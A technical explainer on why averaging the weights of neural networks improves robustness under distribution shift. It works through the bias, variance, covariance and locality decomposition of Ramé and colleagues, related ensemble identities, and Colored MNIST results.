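# The bias, variance, covariance and locality decomposition of weight-averaged models under distribution shift

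## Background: averaging weights, and two kinds of distribution shift

Weight averaging combines several neural networks, called members, into one. Each weight (a number that training adjusts) in the combined network is the mean, sometimes a weighted mean, of the corresponding weights in the members. People use the technique largely because the combined network often performs better than its members on data unlike the training data. A well-known example is CLIP, an image classifier from OpenAI. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports its average accuracy on five test sets that differ from ordinary photographs in various ways. Accuracy was 73.4% for CLIP as released, 68.6% after further training on the task, and 76.9% for the equal average of the two networks. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports the same ranking for average accuracy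 over three such sets, although the original CLIP was the most accurate on one of them.

Averaging weights works surprisingly well given that networks are nonlinear in their weights, so the midpoint between two good settings need not be good. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (DiWA), proposed an explanation that splits the averaged model's expected error into bias, variance, covariance and locality terms. Their theorem concerns models produced by the same kind of training, unlike CLIP and its fine-tuned version.

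### A network as a function of its weights

A network with weights θ maps an input x to an output f(x, θ). The architecture f stays fixed, and training picks θ. Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function. For example, suppose θ = (a, b) and f(x, θ) = a·b·x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute the function x, but their mean, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Real networks also have many weight settings that compute the same function, partly because reordering the units inside a layer doesn't change what the network computes. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging two networks trained from separate random weights gave a classifier no better than guessing. Averages tend to work when the networks share part of their training history, usually through pretraining.

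Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before using it for a particular task. CLIP is pretrained on images from the web and their captions. Its image encoder g and text encoder h each map their input to a vector, and training makes the inner product ⟨g(x), h(s)⟩ large when caption s belongs to image x and small otherwise. To classify an image x without further training, we write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and pick the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with g(x). A pretrained model used without training on the task's data is called a zero-shot model, and we denote its weights by θ0.

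The caption vectors, stacked side by side, form a matrix W. The zero-shot output is then g(x)ᵀW, so the model is an ordinary classifier with a linear last layer and can be trained further. Fine-tuning starts from the weights θ0 and adjusts them to lower the error on the task's labelled examples, which produces the fine-tuned model with weights θ1. Some practitioners adjust every weight ("end-to-end") and others adjust only the last layer W. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on data like the fine-tuning data, but often lowers it on different data.

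### Three practices under one name

"Weight averaging" covers at least three practices, and the theory does not treat them alike.

The oldest form of weight averaging uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of a single training run. The checkpoints share the same starting point, data order and settings, and differ only in their number of training steps.

Another method is to average the final weights of several fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained network. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) 72 times, with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter fixes before training). The plain average of all the runs scored 51.45% on five shifted test sets, against 47.83% for the run with the best ImageNet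 accuracy. That run is the one an experimenter would ordinarily keep, but another may have scored higher on the shifted sets. *Model soups* also describes a "greedy" version, which sorts the runs by accuracy on held-out data and adds each one only if the average gets no worse. DiWA also averages separate runs, which Ramé and colleagues preferred to checkpoints from a single run because their predictions vary more.

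Finally there is the average of a zero-shot model with its own fine-tuned descendant. Wortsman and colleagues' 2021 procedure goes by the name WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", and has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model θ0 on the task's data in the standard way, which gives θ1.
2. Choose a mixing weight α between 0 and 1 and use the single network f(x, (1−α)θ0 + αθ1).

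At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Trying another α requires another evaluation but no new training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the future data. The procedure needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, since otherwise θ0 would contribute nothing as a classifier. Unlike in the other practices, only one of the two averaged models has been trained on the task's data.

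### Weight average and output ensemble

An older way of combining networks leaves their weights alone. An output ensemble runs all its members on the same input and averages their outputs. For M members with weights θ1, …, θM (here just a numbering) the two constructions are

- weight average: f(x, (θ1 + … + θM)/M)
- output ensemble: (f(x, θ1) + … + f(x, θM))/M

The ensemble needs M network passes for every prediction, while the weight average needs one. But the ensemble cannot collapse as the toy network did. With members (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it correctly outputs x.

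When the output is linear in the weights that differ between members, the two constructions are the same thing. This happens in WiSE-FT if fine-tuning touches only the last layer. The encoder g is then common to both members, and

g(x)ᵀ((1−α)W0 + αW1) = (1−α)·g(x)ᵀW0 + α·g(x)ᵀW1,

whose right-hand side is an output ensemble with shares 1−α and α. End-to-end fine-tuning breaks the identity, and how near the two then stay is partly an empirical matter. In the 72-run experiment they were fairly near: Wortsman and colleagues report 81.19% for the ensemble and 79.97% for the plain weight average on ImageNet, with the order reversed on the shifted sets (50.77% and 51.45%). DiWA's theory leans on this closeness. Statisticians have had an error formula for ensembles since the 1990s, and Ramé and colleagues carry it over to weight averages at the price of a correction.

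### Diversity shift, correlation shift and support mismatch

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. Under diversity shift, the new data look different from the training data, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to handle drawings. Under correlation shift, the images look the same as before, but a cue that used to predict the label no longer does. The distinction matters in practice because none of the 16 training algorithms the paper tested on seven datasets consistently beat ordinary training under both kinds of shift.

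Their definitions start from the features of an input that do not determine its label, such as the colour of a digit or the style of a picture. Let z be a value of such features, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) at test. Some values occur in only one of the two environments; call that set S. The values that occur in both, but go with different labels, make up the set T. Then

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

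D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If all training images are photographs and all test images drawings, style falls wholly in S and D_div = ½(1 + 1) = 1. For correlation shift, suppose half the digits are red and half green in both environments, and red goes with label 1 in 90% of training cases but in 10% of test cases. Each colour then contributes ½ · 0.5 · (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.4, and D_cor = 0.8. (Both calculations use invented numbers.)

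The relevant features of a real dataset do not come labelled, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples and applied the formulas to the features it had learned. Some of their estimates:

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | one of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches appears only at test | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
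| OfficeHome | the same idea with art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a fresh collection meant to reproduce ImageNet's test set | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |

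The results for PACS and Colored MNIST are as expected, but the ImageNet rows are harder to accept. ImageNet-R goes from photographs to artworks much as PACS does, yet its estimated diversity shift is tiny. The estimator is also noisy in places. For one dataset of hospital tissue slides, it gave a diversity shift of 1.07 ± 0.80, above the theoretical maximum of 1. These doubts matter because Ramé and colleagues expect weight averaging to help under diversity shift and fail under correlation shift, and ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R are among the five test sets on which WiSE-FT did so well.

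Ramé and colleagues borrow the two names but define them more simply, in terms of the inputs themselves. Diversity shift (which they equate with "covariate shift") is any change in the distribution of inputs, p(x). Correlation shift ("concept shift") is any change in the distribution of labels given the input, p(y|x). Support mismatch is the part of diversity shift where test inputs have zero probability in training.

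The two sets of definitions do not quite match, though the following comparison comes from neither paper. Suppose 90% of the training photographs were taken by day and 10% by night, the test set reverses the proportions, and the time of day is unrelated to the label. Ramé and colleagues would call this diversity shift without support mismatch. Under the definitions of Ye and colleagues there is no shift, because both times of day occur in both environments, making D_div zero, and neither predicts the label, making D_cor zero. Their diversity shift is closer to support mismatch. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) adds some confusion by describing diversity shift as test data from a region unseen in training and also calling it a generalisation of covariate shift.

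Colored MNIST raises a related difficulty. If a digit's shape fully determined its label, reversing the colours would leave p(y|x) unchanged and only make formerly rare images common. Under the definition based on inputs, that is diversity shift. It counts as correlation shift under both definitions only if the shape leaves some uncertainty about the label that the colour helps to resolve. Ramé and colleagues treat Colored MNIST as their standard example of correlation shift. From here on, this report uses the three terms as they do, because their theorems rely on those definitions.

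### Bias and variance

The last ingredient is a much older identity about squared error. Ramé and colleagues write l for a learning procedure, meaning everything random that goes into producing a network: the sample of training data, the hyperparameters, the order of the batches, the number of steps and so on. Let θ(l) be the weights that come out, and let f̄(x) be the prediction on input x averaged over all the learning procedures one might have drawn. For an input x with correct output y,

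E_l[(y − f(x, θ(l)))²] = (y − f̄(x))² + E_l[(f(x, θ(l)) − f̄(x))²].

Here E_l is the average over learning procedures. The gap y − f̄(x) is the bias, and the last term is the variance, the expected squared distance between one network's prediction and the average prediction. The identity follows from writing y − f as (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f) and squaring. The cross term, 2(y − f̄)(f̄ − f), averages to zero over l because f̄ is the average of f.

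Suppose the correct output is 1, and four equally likely learning procedures produce networks that predict 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average prediction is 0.7, so the bias is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. The deviations from 0.7 are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the variance, which is the mean of their squares, is 0.05. The squared bias and the variance add up to 0.14, which equals the mean of the squared errors 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 and 0. An output ensemble of all four networks would predict 0.7, which removes the variance and leaves an error of 0.09, the squared bias.

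Averaging both terms over the test inputs gives the expected error on a test set. Distribution shift enters the formula because the learning procedures use data from the training distribution, while x and y come from the test distribution. Ramé and colleagues assume noiseless labels, so there is no further term for randomness in y. They also use squared error, but nearly all the experiments report accuracy, for which the identity does not hold exactly.

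Bias and variance here are properties of a training procedure, not of a single trained network. The run above that predicted 1.0 made no error, but the procedure that produced it has a bias of 0.3 on that input. Bias and variance therefore depend on which procedures the average is taken over. Members are identically distributed if each is drawn from the same distribution over learning procedures, whether or not the draws are independent. The 72 runs in *Model soups* are identically distributed because one random search produced them all. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant are not, because fine-tuning did not produce the zero-shot weights θ0.

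## The decomposition step by step, and what it guarantees

Ramé and colleagues derive their formula for squared error in three steps. They take a known expression for the expected error of an output ensemble, show that a weight average makes almost the same predictions as the ensemble when the members' weights are close together, and substitute one result into the other.

### The error of an output ensemble

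The bias-variance identity describes a single network. Ueda and Nakano (1996) extended it to output ensembles of M members in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) point out in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* that Markowitz had published an equivalent formula for investment portfolios in 1952. In a portfolio, spreading money over several shares lowers risk only to the extent that the shares do not rise and fall together.

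For an input x with correct output y, let f̄(x) again be the prediction averaged over learning procedures, and let δm = f(x, θm) − f̄(x) be member m's deviation from it. The ensemble's error is then

y − f_ens(x) = (y − f̄(x)) − (δ1 + … + δM)/M.

Now square both sides and average over the learning procedures. As for a single network, the cross term vanishes, which leaves the squared bias plus the expected square of the mean deviation. The square (δ1 + … + δM)² contains M squares of single deviations and M(M−1) products of two different members' deviations. Since the members are identically distributed, every square has the same expected value, the variance var(x) = E[δm²]. The expected value of a product is the covariance, cov(x) = E[δm·δm′]. (If some pairs of members are more alike than others, cov(x) is the average over pairs.) Dividing by M² gives

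E[(y − f_ens(x))²] = bias²(x, y) + (1/M)·var(x) + ((M−1)/M)·cov(x).

The covariance is positive when two members tend to land on the same side of the average prediction. Averaging doesn't cancel these shared deviations. Brown and colleagues give a more general form in which the members need not be alike. The bias term is then the square of the members' mean bias, and the variance and covariance terms are means over members and over pairs of members, respectively.

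### From outputs to weights

So far the formula has nothing to do with averaging weights. To carry it over, Ramé and colleagues expand each member's output around the weight average. Let θ_WA be the mean of the members' weights and Δm = θm − θ_WA the distance and direction from that mean to member m. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x, θm) = f(x, θ_WA) + ∇f(x, θ_WA)·Δm + O(‖Δm‖²).

Here ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight, ‖Δm‖ is the length of Δm, and the last term stands for a remainder no larger than some constant times ‖Δm‖² when ‖Δm‖ is small. Average this equation over the M members. The left side becomes the output of the ensemble. On the right, the middle terms add up to ∇f·(Δ1 + … + ΔM)/M, which is zero, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. The result is their Lemma 1:

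f_WA(x) = f_ens(x) + O(Δ²), where Δ is the largest of the ‖Δm‖.

The toy network from the previous section, f(x, θ) = a·b·x, illustrates the cancellation. The members (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) output 1.21x and 0.81x, so the ensemble predicts 1.01x, while the weight average (1, 1) predicts x. Each member differs from the weight average by about 0.2x, but in opposite directions, so the ensemble differs from it by only 0.01x. With the members (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first-order terms also cancel, but the remainder is the entire output. The lemma therefore helps only if the members are close enough together for the remainder to be small, and it doesn't specify how close that is.

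The lemma also applies to the loss, because a small change in a prediction changes its squared error by at most a proportional amount. The squared errors of the two combined predictors therefore also differ by O(Δ²).

### The combined formula

Substituting the ensemble's error into Lemma 1, and averaging over test inputs, gives Proposition 1 of Ramé and colleagues:

E[error of the weight average] = E_(x,y)[bias²(x, y) + (1/M)·var(x) + ((M−1)/M)·cov(x)] + O(Δ̄²).

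The outer average on the right is over the test distribution. The last term is the locality term, where Δ̄² is the expected value of Δ² over draws of the M members. The proof doesn't require the test distribution to differ from the training distribution, so the formula also holds when they are the same. A shift can affect the error only by changing the sizes of the terms.

To illustrate how the terms combine, suppose the squared bias is 0.10, the variance is 0.06 and the covariance is 0.02. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the locality term.

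| Members M | Variance part | Covariance part | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.122 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.020 | 0.120 |

Regrouping the terms gives bias² + cov + (var − cov)/M, which is 0.12 + 0.04/M here. Adding members never reduces the error below 0.12, the sum of the squared bias and the covariance. Adding a second member achieves half of the possible reduction, and a total of twenty members achieves 95% of it.

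The covariance enters with a plus sign, so shared deviations make the average worse. *The Mean is the Mirage* (Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2026), which concerns merging image classifiers from different hospitals, restates the decomposition in an appendix as squared bias plus variance minus covariance plus locality. The explanation given for the minus sign is that agreement on correct predictions reduces error. The case where all the members are copies of one network shows that the minus sign is a mistake. There, cov = var, and the average is that same network, with expected error bias² + var, as Proposition 1 gives. With the minus sign, variance and covariance would cancel, and averaging a network with copies of itself would remove all its variance. Later in the same paragraph, Ambekar and colleagues mention the benefits of reducing covariance, which fits the plus sign. Their method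 weights each model by how certain its predictions are on the incoming images and doesn't use the formula, so the mistake doesn't affect their experimental results.

Proposition 1 assumes identically distributed members. Checkpoints from a single run don't satisfy this if we number them in training order, since checkpoint 5 has always trained for longer than checkpoint 1. Ramé and colleagues therefore shuffle the numbers, which makes each θm a random pick from the same set of checkpoints and leaves the weight average unchanged. Shuffling also means that any systematic difference between early and late checkpoints counts as variance, a consequence they don't discuss.

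### What counts as random

The sizes of the terms also depend on what we count as part of the learning procedure. If two procedures are independent, then E[δm·δm′] is the product of two averages that are both zero, so the covariance is zero. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* notes this for estimators fitted to independent datasets. But fine-tuned networks share their pretrained weights and usually their training data.

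Suppose that M runs use one common training set and are otherwise independent. If we treat that set as one random draw among many, then every run's deviation from f̄(x) contains a common part, due to the peculiarities of the set, and the covariance is the expected square of this part. If we treat the set as given, the common part moves into the bias and the covariance becomes zero. In the example above, the three terms would change from 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 to 0.12, 0.04 and 0. Both versions give the same error for every M. (This translation between the two versions is an addition to the published proofs.)

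Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove a related result for a wide range of losses. An experimenter who has only one training set, and varies everything else, will overestimate the bias and underestimate the variance by the same amount. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured both terms directly by training networks on 50 separate portions of 1,000 images each, and found that the estimates from single portions were off in the predicted directions. Resampling the training data reduced the error but did not remove it. In weight averaging, some of the apparent bias in runs on the same data may therefore be covariance, which runs on more varied data could reduce.

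### No worse than a random member

The expected error of one member is bias² + var. Subtracting it from Proposition 1 gives Lemma 3 of Ramé and colleagues:

E[error of the weight average] − E[error of one member] = ((M−1)/M)·E_x[cov(x) − var(x)] + O(Δ̄²) ≤ O(Δ̄²).

The covariance never exceeds the variance. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, or from expanding E[(δm − δm′)²] = 2·var(x) − 2·cov(x), which can't be negative. The covariance equals the variance only if the members always make the same prediction on x.

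So, up to the locality term, the weight average has an expected error no greater than that of a member picked at random. This doesn't guarantee that it does as well as the best member, and experimenters ordinarily keep the run that does best on held-out data. In the previous section's example, the four networks' squared errors average 0.14, and their ensemble has an error of 0.09. But the network that predicted 0.8 has an error of 0.04, and the one that predicted 1.0, the correct output, has none. If we could tell in advance which network was best on the test data, we should use it alone.

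In practice, a few bad runs can cancel most of the benefit of averaging. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, the run with the best validation accuracy out of 20 scored 48.3%, and the plain average of all 20 scored 48.9%. Greedy selection, as in *Model soups*, raised the result to 50.5%, which they attribute to filtering out bad runs. The lemma doesn't rule this out, since a random member is a poor standard of comparison when the runs vary widely in quality.

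### The ambiguity identity

Lemma 3 averages over all the sets of members that one might have trained. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s needs no such averaging. It holds for one particular set of networks and one particular input. For non-negative shares c1, …, cM that add up to 1, and f_ens = Σ cm·fm,

(y − f_ens)² = Σ cm·(y − fm)² − Σ cm·(fm − f_ens)².

The first sum is the average squared error of the members. The second, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity, measures how widely the members' predictions spread around the ensemble's prediction. The identity follows from writing y − fm as (y − f_ens) + (f_ens − fm), squaring it, and taking the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from f_ens sum to zero, which is also why the first-order terms vanish in Lemma 1. For the four networks above, the ambiguity is 0.14 −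 0.09 = 0.05.

Brown and colleagues show how this relates to the covariance. Averaged over learning procedures, the ambiguity of M identically distributed members with equal shares is

((M−1)/M)·(var − cov),

which is exactly the improvement in Lemma 3. The earlier example with two members has an ambiguity of ½·(0.06 − 0.02) = 0.02, and 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.14, as in the table. The two formulas are different accounts of the same quantity. Covariance measures how far members deviate together and adds to the error, while ambiguity measures how far they deviate from each other and reduces it. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, write the expected error as average bias plus average variance minus "diversity". It is easy to see how someone could carry the minus sign over to the covariance.

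The ambiguity identity also strengthens the guarantee. It implies that, for any set of members, the ensemble's squared error on an input is at most the average of the members' squared errors on that input. By Lemma 1, the same is true of the weight average, up to a remainder of O(Δ²). This argument doesn't appear in Ramé and colleagues' paper, but it only combines two results already given. It does not require the members to be identically distributed, and it also works for unequal shares, since the weighted deviations from a weighted mean also sum to zero.

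Sollich and Krogh note that because the ambiguity doesn't contain y, one can estimate it from unlabelled data. Given unlabelled images from the new distribution, an experimenter can estimate how much lower the ensemble's squared error is than the average squared error of its members, without knowing either error.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the ensemble better. Suppose two networks both predict 0.7 when the correct output is 1. Their ambiguity is zero and the ensemble's error is 0.09. If they predicted 0.2 and 1.2 instead, the ambiguity would rise to 0.25, but the members' average error would rise by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.34, and the ensemble would still predict 0.7. In general, as Brown and colleagues show, the spread of the members' predictions contributes to both sums in the identity, so the ambiguity can't be changed on its own.

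### Squared error and accuracy

Squared error makes sense for a classifier, although most of the experiments report accuracy. If the network outputs a probability for each class, we compare these with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences. Each class then has its own bias, variance and covariance, and the formula holds for their sums over classes. *Between Two Extremes* (Brown, Wyatt and Sun, 2005) applies the ensemble formulas to averaged class probabilities. But accuracy can change quite differently from squared error.

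Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and B is correct. One network outputs the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and another outputs (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The first chooses A and the second chooses C, so both are wrong. Their mean is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which chooses B because the networks made different mistakes but both ranked B second. Averaging raises accuracy on this input from zero to 100%, but only reduces the squared error from 0.62 to 0.54.

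The opposite can also happen. Suppose there are two classes, and three networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. A randomly chosen network has a two-in-three chance of being right, but the ensemble is wrong because the mean probability is 0.43. Lemma 3 still holds, since the ensemble's squared error is 0.64 and the members' average is 0.75.

A different decomposition might give a guarantee for accuracy itself. Statisticians have tried several for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* (Domingos, 2000) lists problems with the earlier attempts. In one, the variance can be negative, and in another it can be zero even though the learner's predictions change with the training data. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* offers a version in which the variance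 is never negative. Domingos's own approach, set out at greater length in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, defines bias and variance for any loss and reduces to the usual identity for squared error.

Wood and colleagues point out that for the 0-1 loss, the natural counterparts of noise, bias and variance still do not in general add up to the expected error, and that the effect of diversity depends on the labels. An example with two classes shows why. Suppose that on some input 80% of training runs give one answer and 20% give the other. If the majority answer is right, a random run is wrong 20% of the time, and a vote among many independent runs is almost never wrong. If the majority answer is wrong, a random run is wrong 80% of the time, and the vote is almost always wrong. Variance therefore increases the error on inputs where the majority answer is right and reduces it where the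 majority answer is wrong.

A vote therefore helps overall only if the inputs that most runs classify correctly outweigh the others. This seems a safe assumption for a good classifier under a mild shift. It is not safe on a test set that most runs get wrong, and neither Proposition 1 nor Lemma 3 would reveal the problem.

### Cross-entropy, and whether ensembling changes the bias

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the network assigns probability p to the correct class. Ramé and colleagues say their results may extend to other losses. Cross-entropy has an exact decomposition into bias and variance, but it requires a different definition of the average prediction f̄.

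Squared error and cross-entropy both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Take a convex function F, draw its tangent at the prediction g, and measure the gap between function and tangent at the target y:

D(y, g) = F(y) − F(g) − ∇F(g)·(y − g).

With F(t) = t², the divergence D(y, g) is the squared error (y − g)². With F(t) = Σ tk·ln tk, summed over classes k, it is the cross-entropy for a target with a single correct class. For each such loss, the central prediction is the point z that minimises the expected divergence D(z, g) to the predictions g of randomly drawn members. The expected loss is the loss of the central prediction (the bias) plus the expected divergence from it to a member's prediction (the variance).

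For squared error, the central prediction is the plain mean. For cross-entropy, it is a geometric mean, computed by averaging the members' log-probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If an ensemble averages probabilities instead of log-probabilities, its central prediction can differ from that of its members. Gupta and colleagues prove that the bias may then go up or down.

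Their proof uses a small example. A procedure produces the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.4) for two classes, each half the time. The central prediction gives the first class a probability of 0.710. If we average the probabilities of two independent members, the central prediction of the resulting ensemble moves to 0.705. Working out the terms gives these rounded figures:

| Correct class | Members | Bias | Variance | Expected cross-entropy |
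|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.342 | 0.025 | 0.367 |
| first | 2 | 0.349 | 0.012 | 0.362 |
| second | 1 | 1.238 | 0.025 | 1.263 |
| second | 2 | 1.221 | 0.012 | 1.233 |

Averaging makes the central prediction a little less confident. That increases the bias if the prediction leaned toward the correct answer and reduces it if the prediction leaned away from it. The total loss falls in both cases because −ln p is a convex function of p, so the loss of an average probability never exceeds the average loss. With cross-entropy, an output ensemble is therefore still guaranteed to be no worse than a random member, but ensembling no longer leaves the bias unchanged.

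Averaging log-probabilities instead leaves the bias unchanged. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) explains that this is one case of a general rule, in which each Bregman divergence has its own "dual average" that preserves the bias. For squared error, the dual average is the ordinary mean. The loss of such an ensemble is also no greater than the average loss of its members.

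Gupta and colleagues compared averaging probabilities with averaging log-probabilities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ensembles of increasing size whose networks started from different random weights. The bias stayed roughly constant when they averaged log-probabilities, as expected, and fell when they averaged probabilities. Variance fell by similar amounts either way, so averaging probabilities gave the lower loss, although most of its improvement still came from the fall in variance. The theory does not require the bias to fall, and the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so it is an open question whether the same would happen under distribution shift.

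They also found lower bias when the members differed in their settings. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of networks with 28, 40 or 52 layers had lower bias and higher variance than ensembles of a single depth. It did better overall than an ensemble of 40-layer networks with about the same number of weights. Mixing networks of different widths also lowered the bias, but the extra variance cancelled the benefit. This effect is partly separate from the choice of loss, because a new mixture of settings is a new distribution over learning procedures. Its average prediction changes, so its bias can differ from that of any one setting even under squared error. Averaging more members from a given mixture still does not change the squared-error bias.

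The papers discussed here don't address which of the two kinds of ensemble a weight average resembles, but Lemma 1 is enough to answer the question. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A log-probability is thus the score minus a number that is the same for all classes. Averaging scores and averaging log-probabilities give the same final probabilities, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes that number.

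If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the weight average is exactly an ensemble of averaged scores, as the previous section showed. For identically distributed members, it then leaves the bias under cross-entropy unchanged. If fine-tuning changes the whole network, Lemma 1 applies to both scores and probabilities, so the weight average is within O(Δ²) of the ensemble that averages scores and of the one that averages probabilities. The two ensembles are therefore within O(Δ²) of each other, and averaging probabilities rather than scores can reduce the bias by at most the order of the locality term. Gupta and colleagues' networks started from separate random weights and were probably far apart, so the effect could be larger there than we should expect among fine-tuned models that stay close together.

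## Bias: the error that averaging similar models leaves in place

Under squared error, an ensemble of identically distributed members has exactly the same bias as a single member. Every member has the same expected prediction f̄(x) on an input x, so the ensemble's expected prediction is

E[(f(x, θ1) + … + f(x, θM))/M] = M·f̄(x)/M = f̄(x).

The members don't have to be independent, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts are correlated. By Lemma 1, the weight average has the same bias up to the locality term. If a training procedure produces networks that give the correct class of some image a probability of 0.2 on average, then averages of a thousand such networks will also give it 0.2 on average. (Unlike models can have biases that partly cancel, which becomes important when one member is a zero-shot model.)

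How much averaging can help therefore depends on how much of the error on the new data is bias.

### Four sources of bias

Ramé and colleagues split the bias according to where it comes from. Let f_S(x) be the correct output for x in the training domain and f_T(x) the correct output in the test domain. Let X_S and X_T be the sets of inputs that have a positive probability in each domain. The squared bias on the test set is the average of (f_T − f̄)² over the test inputs. For inputs that can also occur in training, write

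f_T − f̄ = (f_T − f_S) + (f_S − f̄)

and square it. For the other inputs f_S has no value, so the squared bias stays as it is. The result is their Proposition 4, in which the squared bias is the sum of

- correlation shift: ∫ (f_T − f_S)² p_T(x) dx, over X_T ∩ X_S
- weighted in-distribution bias: ∫ (f_S − f̄)² p_T(x) dx, over X_T ∩ X_S
- interaction: ∫ 2(f_T − f_S)(f_S − f̄) p_T(x) dx, over X_T ∩ X_S
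- support mismatch: ∫ (f_T − f̄)² p_T(x) dx, over the test inputs outside X_S.

Here p_T is the distribution of inputs at test. The correlation shift term measures the change in the correct answers and doesn't involve the networks. The second term is the procedure's bias on the training domain, weighted by how often each input occurs at test.

An invented example has three kinds of test input:

| Test inputs | Share | f_S | f_T | f̄ | Squared bias |
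|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar, same answer | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 · 0.1² = 0.005 |
| familiar, changed answer | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 · 0.9² = 0.243 |
| impossible in training | 20% | none | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 · 0.6² = 0.072 |

The total is 0.320. In terms of Proposition 4, correlation shift contributes 0.300, weighted in-distribution bias 0.008, the interaction −0.060 and support mismatch 0.072.

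The interaction is negative here because the networks' predictions fall slightly short of an answer that has become wrong. Ramé and colleagues say that this can happen by chance. They don't mention that the interaction can never be positive for a classifier whose correct outputs are 0 or 1 and whose predictions lie between them. A prediction that falls short of the old answer always errs towards the other one, which is correct wherever the answer has changed. A slightly poor fit to the training data therefore reduces the damage from correlation shift.

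To simplify the formula, Ramé and colleagues assume that |f_S(x) − f̄(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X_S, with ε small. The second term is then at most ε². The interaction is at most a constant times ε, provided that f_T − f_S is bounded, as it always is for class labels. This gives Proposition 2:

squared bias = correlation shift + support mismatch + O(ε).

If the average prediction on the familiar inputs in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the squared bias would be 0.366, close to the 0.372 that these two terms alone give.

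The assumption requires a large enough network, representative training data and sensible training settings. Ramé and colleagues consider it realistic for DiWA, which keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run. They are less sure that it holds for an earlier method that averages every checkpoint from the hundredth batch onwards, because a hundred batches are too few to fit the training data.

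### The test on Colored MNIST

If correlation shift dominates, Proposition 2 implies that averaging should do little good. Ramé and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built from images of handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
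3. Colour the digit red or green to match its final label, but use the wrong colour with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9, depending on the domain.

The colour thus matches the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images, depending on the domain. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes that a network that uses only colour scores about 10% on the last domain, where the correlation is reversed. A network that ignores colour can reach 75% on any of the three.

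Ramé and colleagues held out each domain in turn and trained on the other two, using validation data from the training domains to select models. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Held-out domain | Single model | Output ensemble of 20 | Weight average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour matches 90% | 71.5 ± 0.4 | 71.0 ± 0.2 | 69.1 ± 0.8 |
| colour matches 80% | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.2 | 72.6 ± 0.4 |
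| colour matches 10% | 10.3 ± 0.2 | 9.9 ± 0.0 | 10.6 ± 0.1 |
| mean | 51.7 | 51.3 | 50.8 |

As predicted, averaging did not help, and a weight average of 60 runs did no better (50.6). However, this result is not a clean test of the theory.

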